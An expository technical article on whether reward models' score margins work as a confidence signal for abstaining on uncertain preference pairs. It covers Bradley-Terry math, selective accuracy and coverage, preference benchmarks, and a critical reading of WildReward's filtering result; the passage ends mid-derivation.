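# Score margin as a confidence signal: accuracy and coverage when reward models abstain on uncertain pairs

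## Reward models, score margins and abstention

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score that estimates how good people would find the response. To compare two responses to the same prompt, one scores each and picks the higher-scoring one. Researchers often interpret a wide gap between the scores as a confident choice and a narrow gap as a doubtful one. This suggests that the model would make fewer mistakes if it abstained when the gap was small. It would then judge fewer pairs, but it would usually be right about a larger share of them.

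Developers usually make a reward model by copying an existing language model, replacing its final layers with a linear layer that has a single output, and training the copy on preference pairs (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench*, 2024). Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The label for which response is better may come from a human annotator, an automatic check such as running code against tests, or another language model. *RewardBench* notes that accuracy on several older test sets tops out between 60 and 70% because the human annotators disagree.

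The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. One such algorithm, RLOO, uses a response's score only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLOO therefore needs only score differences from the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering data and "best-of-N" sampling, where a system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

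Scores can also produce new preference labels. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used a language model to rate responses from 1 to 5, then took the highest- and lowest-rated response to each prompt as chosen and rejected. This gave 245,898 pairs, with a mean gap of 3.77 points and a gap of at least two points in 97.9% of them. The gaps are this wide mostly because the method keeps only the two extremes from a pool of very unequal models.

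Some reward models return no score. *RRC* (2026) sorts current designs into discriminative models, which give a scalar score, and generative models, which take both responses at once and output a token, A or B, for the better one. A language model prompted or trained to give such verdicts is called a judge. Judges often write out their reasoning first, which makes them slower and more expensive to run.

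### The Bradley-Terry model

Training needs a rule that connects scores to preferences, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it gives the probability that people prefer y₁ as

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a score gap of 1.1, σ(1.1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 1/1.333 ≈ 0.75, so the higher-scoring response should win three times out of four, or at odds of 3 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1.

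To fit the scores, developers minimise the average over all training pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A pair contributes a loss of 0.29 if the chosen response leads by 1.1, 0.69 if the scores tie, and 1.39 if the chosen response trails by 1.1. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin equals one minus the probability the model gives to the label, so it is 0.25 when the chosen response leads by 1.1 and 0.75 when it trails by 1.1. The gradient never reaches zero, so training continues to widen the margin on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

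Only the difference between scores appears in these formulas. Xu and colleagues draw the consequence: add any amount that depends on the prompt alone to every score, and each Bradley-Terry probability stays where it was. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not better, in any sense the training fixes, than a response that scores 2 on another. This is why people look for confidence in the gap and ignore the height of the scores. (Whether a gap of 1.1 really goes with being right 75% of the time is a matter of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.)

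Judges have a gap of the same kind. A judge assigns a probability to each of its two verdict tokens, and Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, define its confidence as

c = |log P(A) − log P(B)|.

For a Bradley-Terry model, that definition gives the logarithm of σ(m)/(1 − σ(m)), which equals m, the score gap itself. Both numbers are therefore log-odds, so results about one are at least a reasonable guide to the other.

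### Signed and absolute margins

"Margin" can mean two quantities, and confusing them invalidates an evaluation. The signed margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, so computing it requires the label. It is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly and negative when it doesn't. The absolute margin is the absolute difference between the two scores. It needs no label, so a working system can use it to decide whether to answer. From here on, "margin" alone means the absolute margin.

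*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports reward model scores for three responses to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat. A correct response, which says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scores 4.48. A copy that wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" scores 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scores 4.66. The signed margin of the correct response is +0.01 over the short wrong one and −0.18 over the long wrong one. A system that abstained when the absolute margin was below 0.1 would therefore abstain on the pair it ranked correctly and keep the pair it ranked incorrectly.

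Suppose an evaluator instead filtered these two pairs on the signed margin, keeping those above zero. Only the correct verdict would remain. Accuracy would be 100%, as it would for any dataset and any threshold of zero or higher, because a verdict is correct when its signed margin is positive. Even a reward model that assigned scores at random would reach 100%. A valid test therefore has to filter on the absolute margin and use the labels only afterwards, to count how many of the remaining verdicts are correct.

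Published descriptions do not always make clear whether the filter used the signed or the absolute margin. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats the score margin "between chosen and rejected responses" as a proxy for confidence and plots accuracy for predictions whose margin exceeds a threshold. Read literally, this is the signed margin, which is positive only when the model ranks the pair correctly, so accuracy would be 100% at any threshold of zero or above. The plot is informative only if the filter used the absolute margin. Zhu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by writing the absolute value in their formula.

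### Abstention, coverage and selective accuracy

To abstain is to give no verdict on a pair because the confidence signal falls below a threshold. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set this up with two functions, one that produces an answer and one that produces a confidence score. For a reward model the answer is the higher-scoring response and the confidence is the margin. With a threshold τ, the two quantities of interest are

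coverage = pairs with margin ≥ τ, divided by all pairs;

selective accuracy = correct verdicts among pairs with margin ≥ τ, divided by pairs with margin ≥ τ.

Selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage as τ increases from zero gives the accuracy-coverage curve, which researchers often summarize by the area under it.

In a hypothetical example, a reward model gets 760 of 1,000 pairs right. At some threshold it answers 600 of them and gets 510 right, so coverage is 60% and selective accuracy rises from 76% to 85%. It would have got 150 of the 400 declined pairs wrong and 250 right. When a model starts out well above chance, abstention nearly always discards more correct verdicts than incorrect ones. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on what happens to the declined pairs.

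A threshold chosen for one model doesn't transfer to another, because each model has its own scale. Zhu and colleagues have their judge reconsider its verdict when its log-odds fall below a default cut-off of 5. The ratings behind *Apertus 1.5* run from 1 to 5, so the gap between two ratings can't exceed 4 and no pair would reach that cut-off. Thresholds on the two scales can be compared by coverage, the share of pairs that meet the threshold.

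Abstention is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters from input corrupted by worn type and device noise. The design had one channel for each character and one for rejection, and one of its two criteria was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection.

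Chow's rule is to answer only when the probability of the most likely class reaches a threshold set by the relative penalties for errors and rejections. For preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model gives the higher-scoring response a probability σ(margin) of being preferred. This probability rises with the margin, so thresholding either one is equivalent. If the penalty for declining a pair is a quarter of the penalty for getting it wrong, the system should abstain when the probability of being right is under 0.75, or equivalently when the margin is under 1.1. Even if the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't hold exactly, no other rule that uses only the margin can get higher accuracy at the same coverage, as long as the probability of being right rises with the margin. The Schrödinger pairs show that individual cases can violate this condition.

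*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) shaped much of the current vocabulary of coverage and risk. It adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve, assuming that a perfect classifier exists and the labels contain no noise. Even under these assumptions, a learner that must guarantee zero errors does best by rejecting every input to which the rules still consistent with its training data give different labels. Thresholding a confidence score, which the paper calls the commonly used heuristic, is not optimal. For some classes of rule, including linear classifiers, a zero-error guarantee can in the worst case force the learner to reject every input. Preference labels are far from noise-free, so there is no basis for expecting stronger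 guarantees from reward models. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv) later brought the reject option to deep networks, with a risk level that the user sets.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) contrasts two ways of posing the abstention problem for pairs. The first, used in Chow's rule, assigns a penalty to each abstention, but it is hard to choose the right penalty for skipping a pair. The second fixes a target coverage, say 80% of pairs, and seeks the best performance that meets it. Someone with a fixed budget for human review will usually find the coverage target easier to state.

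### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks turn up again and again in this literature.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Its Chat section is fairly easy, while Chat Hard consists of trick questions and responses that narrowly miss the instruction. The Safety section tests whether a reward model favors refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Reasoning, the largest section with 1,431 pairs, pairs correct code and mathematics with flawed versions. Test sets from older preference datasets count at half weight in the overall score. A model is correct on a pair when it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gets 50%.

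RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is harder than the original RewardBench, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it. It has roughly 1,870 prompts, mostly unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the model must pick the one right response out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model's result on Ties depends partly on whether the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among its scores for the right ones. Few benchmarks take into account the size of a score gap as well as its direction.

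RM-Bench separates the effects of substance and style on reward model accuracy. For 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues prepared every chosen and rejected response in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. Normal accuracy is the average over comparisons in which both responses have the same style. In Easy comparisons the chosen response has the longer or more heavily formatted style, and in Hard comparisons the rejected response does. A model that rewards length and formatting will therefore score well on Easy comparisons and poorly on Hard ones.

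*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. One part measures human preference with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. The other measures correctness with 2,555 prompts, each with 32 sampled responses and an answer that a program can check. Frick and colleagues report twelve metrics, including pairwise accuracy. For the human votes, they leave out pairs that voters called a tie.

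*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 scenarios, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness, with over 18,000 pairs. GPT-4 labeled the pairs by rating each response on a five-point scale, and Zhou and colleagues kept the test hard by including only pairs whose ratings differ by less than 2.5. When they asked people to compare 200 pairs, GPT-4's label matched the human choice about 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness, so an "error" on RMB is sometimes an error in the label. The benchmark also has a best-of-N part, where a model passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser in a list.

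*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), the smallest of these benchmarks, has 350 pairs of responses covering knowledge (154 pairs), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). Both responses in a pair come from the same model, and one is objectively correct while the other is subtly incorrect. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, because the order of the responses can sway its decision. A judge that contradicts itself, or declares a tie both times, is marked wrong on that pair.

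As that last rule makes explicit, the headline figure for all six is accuracy with every pair answered. A model gets no credit for abstaining, and except in Ties, a verdict counts the same however small the score gap. The table gives the full-coverage accuracies, in per cent, that Peng and colleagues report for three scalar reward models. They trained WildReward-8B themselves, using the reactions of chatbot users instead of preference pairs.

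| Reward model | RewardBench | JudgeBench | PPE human votes | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 |

Each entry is the accuracy at full coverage, the right-hand end of an accuracy-coverage curve, where the threshold is zero. The Skywork model scores 94.3% on RewardBench, which leaves few errors for abstention to remove. On the Hard pairs of RM-Bench it scores 42.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

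## What happens when small-margin pairs are filtered out

Measuring what a reward model gains by abstaining requires a set of labeled pairs but no retraining. The procedure has five steps.

1. Score both responses in every pair.
2. Compute the margin for each pair.
3. Pick a threshold and drop every pair whose margin falls below it.
4. Compare the remaining verdicts with the labels, and record coverage and selective accuracy.
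5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many thresholds and plot the results.

The model scores each response once, and all later calculations reuse the stored scores, so a full accuracy-coverage curve takes about as much compute as a single accuracy figure.

Coverage changes only when the threshold passes a pair's margin, so the observed margins are the only thresholds worth trying. To reach a particular coverage, an evaluator can sort the pairs by margin and drop the smallest until the desired fraction remains. But when a judge gives whole-number ratings, for example, hundreds of pairs may share one margin, leaving no threshold that gives exactly 80% coverage. The optimal rule in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* handles ties by randomizing. It answers every pair whose expected risk is below a cut-off, declines every pair above it, and abstains on pairs exactly at the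 cut-off with a probability chosen to meet the target coverage.

### A worked example with ten pairs

Suppose a reward model compares ten pairs and gets three wrong, with margins of 1.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Each row of the table shows the result of setting the threshold to that row's margin, so the model answers that pair and every pair above it.

| Margin | Verdict | Pairs answered | Correct | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
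|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | right | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 2.6 | right | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% |
| 2.2 | right | 3 | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| 1.9 | wrong | 4 | 3 | 40% | 75% |
| 1.5 | right | 5 | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 1.1 | right | 6 | 5 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.8 | right | 7 | 6 | 70% | 86% |
| 0.5 | wrong | 8 | 6 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.3 | right | 9 | 7 | 90% | 78% |
| 0.1 | wrong | 10 | 7 | 100% | 70% |

Filtering out small-margin pairs raises accuracy from 70% on all ten pairs to 80% on the five with the largest margins, but the improvement isn't steady. Accuracy rises to 86% at 70% coverage, falls to 75% at 40% coverage, and reaches 100% only when the misjudged pair with a margin of 1.9 is excluded. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.9 would discard three more verdicts, all of them correct, and lower the model's accuracy on the pairs that remain.

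Ten pairs are also far too few to show that margin predicts correctness. If the two were unrelated, the five pairs with the largest margins would still contain at most one of the three errors half the time, giving an accuracy of 80% or higher.

### When a higher threshold raises accuracy

Say the model answers n pairs at the current threshold and gets a fraction A of them right. A higher threshold removes m of those pairs, on which the model was right a fraction a of the time. That leaves nA − ma correct verdicts among n − m pairs, so

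change in accuracy = (nA − ma)/(n − m) − A = m(A − a)/(n − m).

Raising the threshold raises selective accuracy if the removed pairs are less accurate than the full set the model was answering (a < A), and lowers it if they are more accurate (a > A). In the example, removing the wrong verdict at a margin of 0.1 changes accuracy by (0.70 − 0)/9, a gain of 7.8 points. Removing the correct verdict at 0.3 then changes it by (0.778 − 1)/8, a loss of 2.8 points.

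A single verdict is either right or wrong, so a curve drawn pair by pair dips whenever a correct verdict is removed, unless accuracy is already 100%. Real curves are all jagged at this resolution, and a trend shows up only over blocks of pairs. In the example, the bottom five pairs are 60% accurate, against 70% for the whole set, so dropping them raises accuracy by 5 × (0.70 − 0.60)/5, or 10 points. Curves swing more at low coverage because the divisor n − m, the number of pairs left, is smaller, so each removal changes accuracy more.

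*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) proves an equivalent condition for smooth distributions. Selective accuracy increases monotonically with the threshold if and only if, at every threshold, the share of remaining errors located there is at least as large as the share of remaining correct verdicts located there. Loosely, the errors must run out faster than the correct verdicts. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.5 removes three of the six remaining correct verdicts but not the one remaining error, so accuracy falls.

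### Why a rising curve is weak evidence

If accuracy rises as small-margin pairs are filtered out, the margin is related to correctness, since the curve would otherwise be flat apart from noise. The rise establishes little else, although researchers often present it as proof that the margin measures confidence.

Selective accuracy rises whenever the dropped pairs are less accurate than the average of the pairs kept, which is an easy condition to meet. Suppose a large test set is split into four equal bands, from the smallest margins to the largest, with accuracies of 60%, 80%, 75% and 90%. Selective accuracy is 76% on the full set and rises to 82%, 82.5% and 90% as the bands are dropped in order. This steady rise does not reveal that verdicts in the third band are less reliable than those in the second, even though these two bands make up half the dataset.

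Selective accuracy also rises with the threshold under ordinary assumptions about the margins. Jones and colleagues consider signed margins with a symmetric distribution whose cumulative distribution function has a concave logarithm up to the mean. Normal and uniform distributions meet these conditions, as does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same variance. For all of these, selective accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, and falls steadily if it is lower. The rise persists if the distribution is skewed toward correct verdicts, but is no longer guaranteed if it is skewed toward errors. On two of their datasets, accuracy for a group with a left-skewed distribution rose at first and then fell. Observed margin distributions often look roughly normal, so accuracy should rise with the threshold for most models that are right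 more than half the time.

Suppose signed margins follow a bell curve whose mean makes 78% of the verdicts correct. If the model then answers only the half of the pairs with the largest margins, its accuracy rises to about 90%. A published result of 90% at half coverage, from a model that starts at 78%, would therefore be unremarkable.

The curve also doesn't depend on the scale of the margins. Jones and colleagues show that any strictly increasing transformation that treats positive and negative margins alike leaves it unchanged. If all ten margins in the example are cubed, the threshold of 1.5 becomes 3.375, but the model still answers the same five pairs at 80% accuracy. Because only the order of the margins matters, a rising curve doesn't show whether a margin of 1.1 warrants 75% confidence.

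The accuracy-coverage curve is an average over the test set, so it can hide what happens to individual groups. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers on five image and text datasets where models are known to learn shortcuts. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell for the worst-performing group, usually blond men, who are rare in the training data. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence bears on the truth of another, going from full to half coverage raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst.

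### How WildReward produces its scores

Peng and colleagues ran the filtering test on WildReward, their scalar reward model. They released the work in February 2026 and published it at the ACL conference that July. WildReward's unusual training method affects how to read its margins.

The data come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A user's next message sometimes shows what the user thought of the last response. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82% of follow-up messages contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort the follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction. They then recovered some implicit praise from the neutral level and discarded the rest of that level. This left about 186,000 responses labeled 1 (explicit rejection), 2 (error correction),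 3 (positive engagement) or 4 (explicit satisfaction).

Each label belongs to a single response, so there are no pairs for a Bradley-Terry loss. Peng and colleagues instead used ordinal regression, which suits labels that have an order but no fixed spacing. For each response, the model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is the sum of the negative logs of the probabilities assigned to the three correct outcomes. A response with label 3 is above 1 and 2 but not above 3, so if the model's estimates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.8, or about 0.84.

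The score is then

R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3),

which is the expected label. The response above scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7. A second response with probabilities of 0.85, 0.5 and 0.15 scores 2.5, so the margin between them is 0.2.

WildReward scores are limited to the range from 1 to 4, so no margin can exceed 3. The margin is a difference in expected satisfaction, not a log-odds, and WildReward's loss doesn't push two responses to the same prompt apart as the Bradley-Terry loss does. The margin also hides some of the model's uncertainty, because different probabilities can produce the same score. For example, if the probabilities that a rating exceeds 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.5 and 0, the score is 2.5, with the probability split evenly between ratings of 2 and 3. If all three are 0.5, the score is also 2.5, but the probability is split evenly between 1 and 4.

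### The result on RM-Bench Normal

The test used the Normal comparisons of RM-Bench, where both responses have the same style. Peng and colleagues report that accuracy rose consistently as the threshold increased. At a threshold of 0.2, about half the predictions remained and 87% of them were correct. That threshold is one-fifteenth of the widest possible margin, so the model scored the two responses as nearly equal on about half of these pairs. This is plausible because GPT-4o wrote nearly all the benchmark's responses, and many of the rejected ones contain only subtle errors.

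WildReward comes in two sizes, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Peng and colleagues do not state which one produced the curve. Full-coverage accuracy on the same pairs is 77.0% for the smaller model and 78.4% for the larger. The smaller model's figure can safely be treated as the share of all pairs it gets right, because the subset accuracies that Peng and colleagues publish for it average 77.0% when weighted by number of prompts. They would average 76.1% under the official RM-Bench scoring code, which, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes, gives the benchmark's four domains equal weight however many prompts each contains.

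Full-coverage accuracy is then the average of the accuracies on the two halves, and the missing half follows by subtraction. For every 1,000 pairs, at exactly 50% coverage:

| | If the curve is for the 4B model | If the curve is for the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 1,000 pairs | 230 | 216 |
| Errors on the 500 answered | 65 | 65 |
| Errors on the 500 declined | 165 | 151 |
| Correct verdicts among the 500 declined | 335 | 349 |
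| Accuracy on the declined half | 67.0% | 69.8% |

The reward model would still be right on more than two-thirds of the pairs it declines, so the filter discards a little over two correct verdicts for each error it removes. These figures are approximate because coverage is given only as "about half". If coverage is anywhere from 45% to 55%, accuracy on the declined pairs would be between 65% and 71%.

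WildReward reaches 87% accuracy when it declines the half of pairs with the smallest margins. An uninformative confidence signal would leave accuracy at its starting value, which is 77.0% for the smaller model and 78.4% for the larger one. A perfect signal would raise it to 100%, because errors make up less than a quarter of the pairs and would all fit in the declined half. WildReward's margin covers 43% of that distance if the curve is for the smaller model and 40% if it is for the larger one. Bell-shaped margins with the same starting accuracies would reach 89% and 91%, a bit over half the distance. The margin is therefore useful for separating right verdicts from wrong ones, but no better than a generic distribution would predict.

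Some of the improvement might come from the mix of tasks. The smaller model's accuracy differs widely across the subsets of RM-Bench Normal:

| Subset | Prompts | WildReward-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, where the model should prefer a refusal | 284 | 90.4% |
| Chat | 129 | 79.3% |
| Mathematics | 529 | 75.6% |
| Safety, where the model should prefer an answer | 157 | 72.0% |
| Code | 228 | 65.8% |

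If margins were wide on refusals and narrow on code, the filter would keep the easy subsets and accuracy would rise, even if the margin did not predict correctness within any subset. At 50% coverage, this effect could raise accuracy to at most 82.7%, which a filter would reach by keeping all the refusal and chat pairs and filling the remainder with random mathematics pairs. If the curve belongs to the smaller model, then at least 4 of its 10 points of improvement come from the margin separating right from wrong verdicts on the same kind of task. The other 6 could come from either source, and accuracy-coverage curves for each subset would show how much comes from each.

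### Sampling error

Peng and colleagues give the curve without error bars, but these can be estimated from the size of the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error beside every accuracy. For verdicts that are either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. RM-Bench Normal has three pairs for each of 1,327 prompts, or 3,981 pairs, so the answered half is about 1,990 pairs. With p = 0.87, the standard error is 0.75 percentage points and the 95% interval is about ±1.5 points.

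That formula assumes the pairs are independent, but these aren't. The three pairs for a prompt contain the same two answers in three styles, and the shorter and plainer versions are rewrites of the formatted ones. A reward model that misses the mistake in one version will often miss it in the others. Miller uses a clustered standard error for such groups, which adds a term for how strongly results within a group are correlated. On three existing question sets, the clustered error was between 1.1 and 3 times the naive one. With at most three pairs per prompt, the ratio can't exceed √3, about 1.7. The 95% interval around 87% is therefore at worst about ±2.6 points, or 84.4% to 89.6%. If the curve covers only the half of the benchmark that Peng and colleagues held out for their calibration measurement, the interval widens by another factor of 1.4.

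Accuracy is 17 to 20 points higher on the answered half than on the declined half. The standard error of that difference is at most about 2.2 points on the full benchmark, so the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The shortfall against the bell curve is only 2 to 4 points, and chance could account for much of it.

Accuracy estimates become much less reliable at lower coverage. At 5% coverage, about 200 pairs would remain, and they would come from even fewer independent prompts if pairs from the same prompt tend to pass the filter together. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that error bars adjusted for clustering can fail too. In the ten-pair example, all three verdicts with margins of 2.2 or more are right, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if 100% accuracy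 were certain. An exact binomial interval runs from 29% to 100%.

Incorrect labels distort measured accuracy most at very low coverage, where a few of them can outnumber the model's real mistakes. When Jones and colleagues saw accuracy drop there for two groups in MultiNLI, they inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups by hand and found that 17 were labeled incorrectly.

### How far the WildReward result extends

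This curve shows that, on one benchmark of style-matched pairs, WildReward is clearly more accurate when its margin is above 0.2 than when it is below. Peng and colleagues conclude more broadly that the score difference is a "reliable proxy for confidence", which suggests that the pattern would hold for other reward models and other data. They did not test it on either. They compare WildReward with a second reward model on calibration error, but they report the accuracy-coverage curve only for WildReward.

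Most other usable models should also show some rise in accuracy, for the reasons Jones and colleagues give, and Zhu and colleagues found a strong one in a language model acting as a judge. They measured the log-odds between the two verdict tokens of Qwen3-14B on three preference datasets, one general, one of code and one of mathematics. Accuracy increased steadily with the log-odds on all three. Their plots group pairs by confidence and show each group's accuracy separately, so they would reveal a weak band in the middle, like the 75% band in the example above, more clearly than a filtering curve. But Zhu and colleagues measured a judge's log-odds, and WildReward's margin is a difference between two bounded averages, so neither result is much evidence about a scalar model with Bradley-Terry training, whose scores have no bounds.

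An outside evaluation of WildReward-8B tested a different kind of filter. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to many prompts from HelpSteer, where human annotators had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that the reward model scored highest. The responses selected with WildReward had an average human rating of 3.24, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.20 to 3.33 for six other reward models. This filter uses the score of each response, whereas a margin is only the difference between two scores, so the result is not evidence for or against abstaining on small-margin pairs.

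Restricting the test to Normal pairs probably makes the margin look like a better confidence signal than it is. The two responses in a Normal pair match in style, so a bias toward long or heavily formatted answers has little effect on the margin. On Hard pairs, that bias can give the worse response a much higher score. A model that scores below 50% on Hard pairs, as the Skywork model does, could well become less accurate on the pairs it keeps as its threshold rises.

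*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives an example of fuller reporting, though it studies a different problem, whether a model's answers to test questions are correct. It averages its accuracy-coverage curves over 15 pairs of models on each benchmark and draws a band of one standard error around them. This shows whether a signal works for models in general or just happens to work for one pair. The equivalent for score margins would be to test several reward models on all three difficulty levels of RM-Bench, with error bars that account for shared prompts.

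Results can also depend on small details of the training data. While preparing WildReward's data, Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels where a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without this correction, the 4B model's accuracy on pairs where it should prefer a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy over all of RM-Bench Normal, weighted by prompts, would still have been about 66%. If its margins were roughly bell-shaped, raising the threshold would increase overall accuracy on the remaining pairs but steadily reduce accuracy on those involving dangerous requests.

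## What the size of a margin means

The size of a margin is informative because the Bradley-Terry model converts score differences into probabilities. If Bradley-Terry held exactly, the margin alone would give the chance that a verdict is correct. Real reward models depart from it in several ways, some of which matter much more for abstention than others.

### From score gap to confidence

Suppose people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and a reward model has learned the true scores. If r₁ is higher than r₂, the verdict is response 1, and the label agrees with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). If r₂ is higher, the verdict is response 2, and the label agrees with probability 1 − σ(r₁ − r₂), which equals σ(r₂ − r₁). Either way the lower score is subtracted from the higher one, so

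P(verdict is correct) = σ(|r₁ − r₂|) = σ(margin).

The expected number of correct verdicts on a set of answered pairs is the sum of σ(margin) over that set. Suppose a system answers a pair with a margin of 0.5 and declines one with a margin of 1.5. Answering the second pair instead of the first adds σ(1.5) − σ(0.5), or about 0.20, to the expected number of correct verdicts and leaves coverage unchanged. Such swaps can improve the result until every answered pair has at least as large a margin as every declined pair, which is the same as applying a threshold to the margin. Thresholding is therefore optimal at a given coverage, even compared with rules that also use the text of the prompt and responses, because the only remaining uncertainty is which annotator labels the pair.

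Even this perfect reward model would disagree with some labels. If the gaps between responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 2, the model matches 78% of the labels. It matches 90% on the half of the pairs with the largest margins and 65% on the other half. In every mismatch, the annotator chose the less commonly preferred response, so improving the model would not raise these figures.

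### What the formula assumes

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what must be true of annotators for the formula to hold. Each response has one fixed true score for its prompt. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. Response 1 therefore wins when r₁ − r₂ is greater than the difference in bias in favor of response 2, which happens with probability σ(r₁ − r₂).

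The shape of the bias distribution matters least. Replacing the logistic distribution of the Bradley-Terry model with a normal one gives Thurstone's model. If both distributions have the same standard deviation, a margin of 5 leaves a 0.7% chance of a mismatch under the logistic and 0.3% under the normal. The probability of being right rises with the margin in both cases, so a threshold is still the best rule and only the stated probabilities change.

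It is less plausible to assume that labels are equally noisy on every prompt, since annotators surely agree more about arithmetic than about poetry. Sun and colleagues model this with an ability parameter β, so that the label is right with probability σ(β × gap). At a gap of 1.1, the label is right 90% of the time when β = 2 and 63% of the time when β = 0.5. A flexible reward model can account for this difference by spacing its scores more widely on arithmetic prompts, but it has to learn to do so.

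A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, however flexible it is. Reducing preferences to single scores can also damage calibration. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for every pair of items in two datasets of rankings, one about films and one about politics. The classifiers' pairwise probabilities were well calibrated, but converting them into one score per item made calibration poor.

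The derivation also assumes that the evaluation labels come from the same people and the same kinds of pairs as the training labels. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a judge calibrated on a reference distribution of comparisons is not guaranteed to be calibrated on comparisons selected in another way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, advises reading the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

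On benchmarks with checkable answers, σ(margin) can't be read as the share of annotators who would prefer the higher-scored response, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who labels it. A margin of 1.1 can still mean 75% confidence there, but only in the sense that the model ranks three-quarters of pairs with that margin correctly.

### What training does and does not fix

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer response 1, and d the gap r₁ − r₂. The expected Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is

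−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

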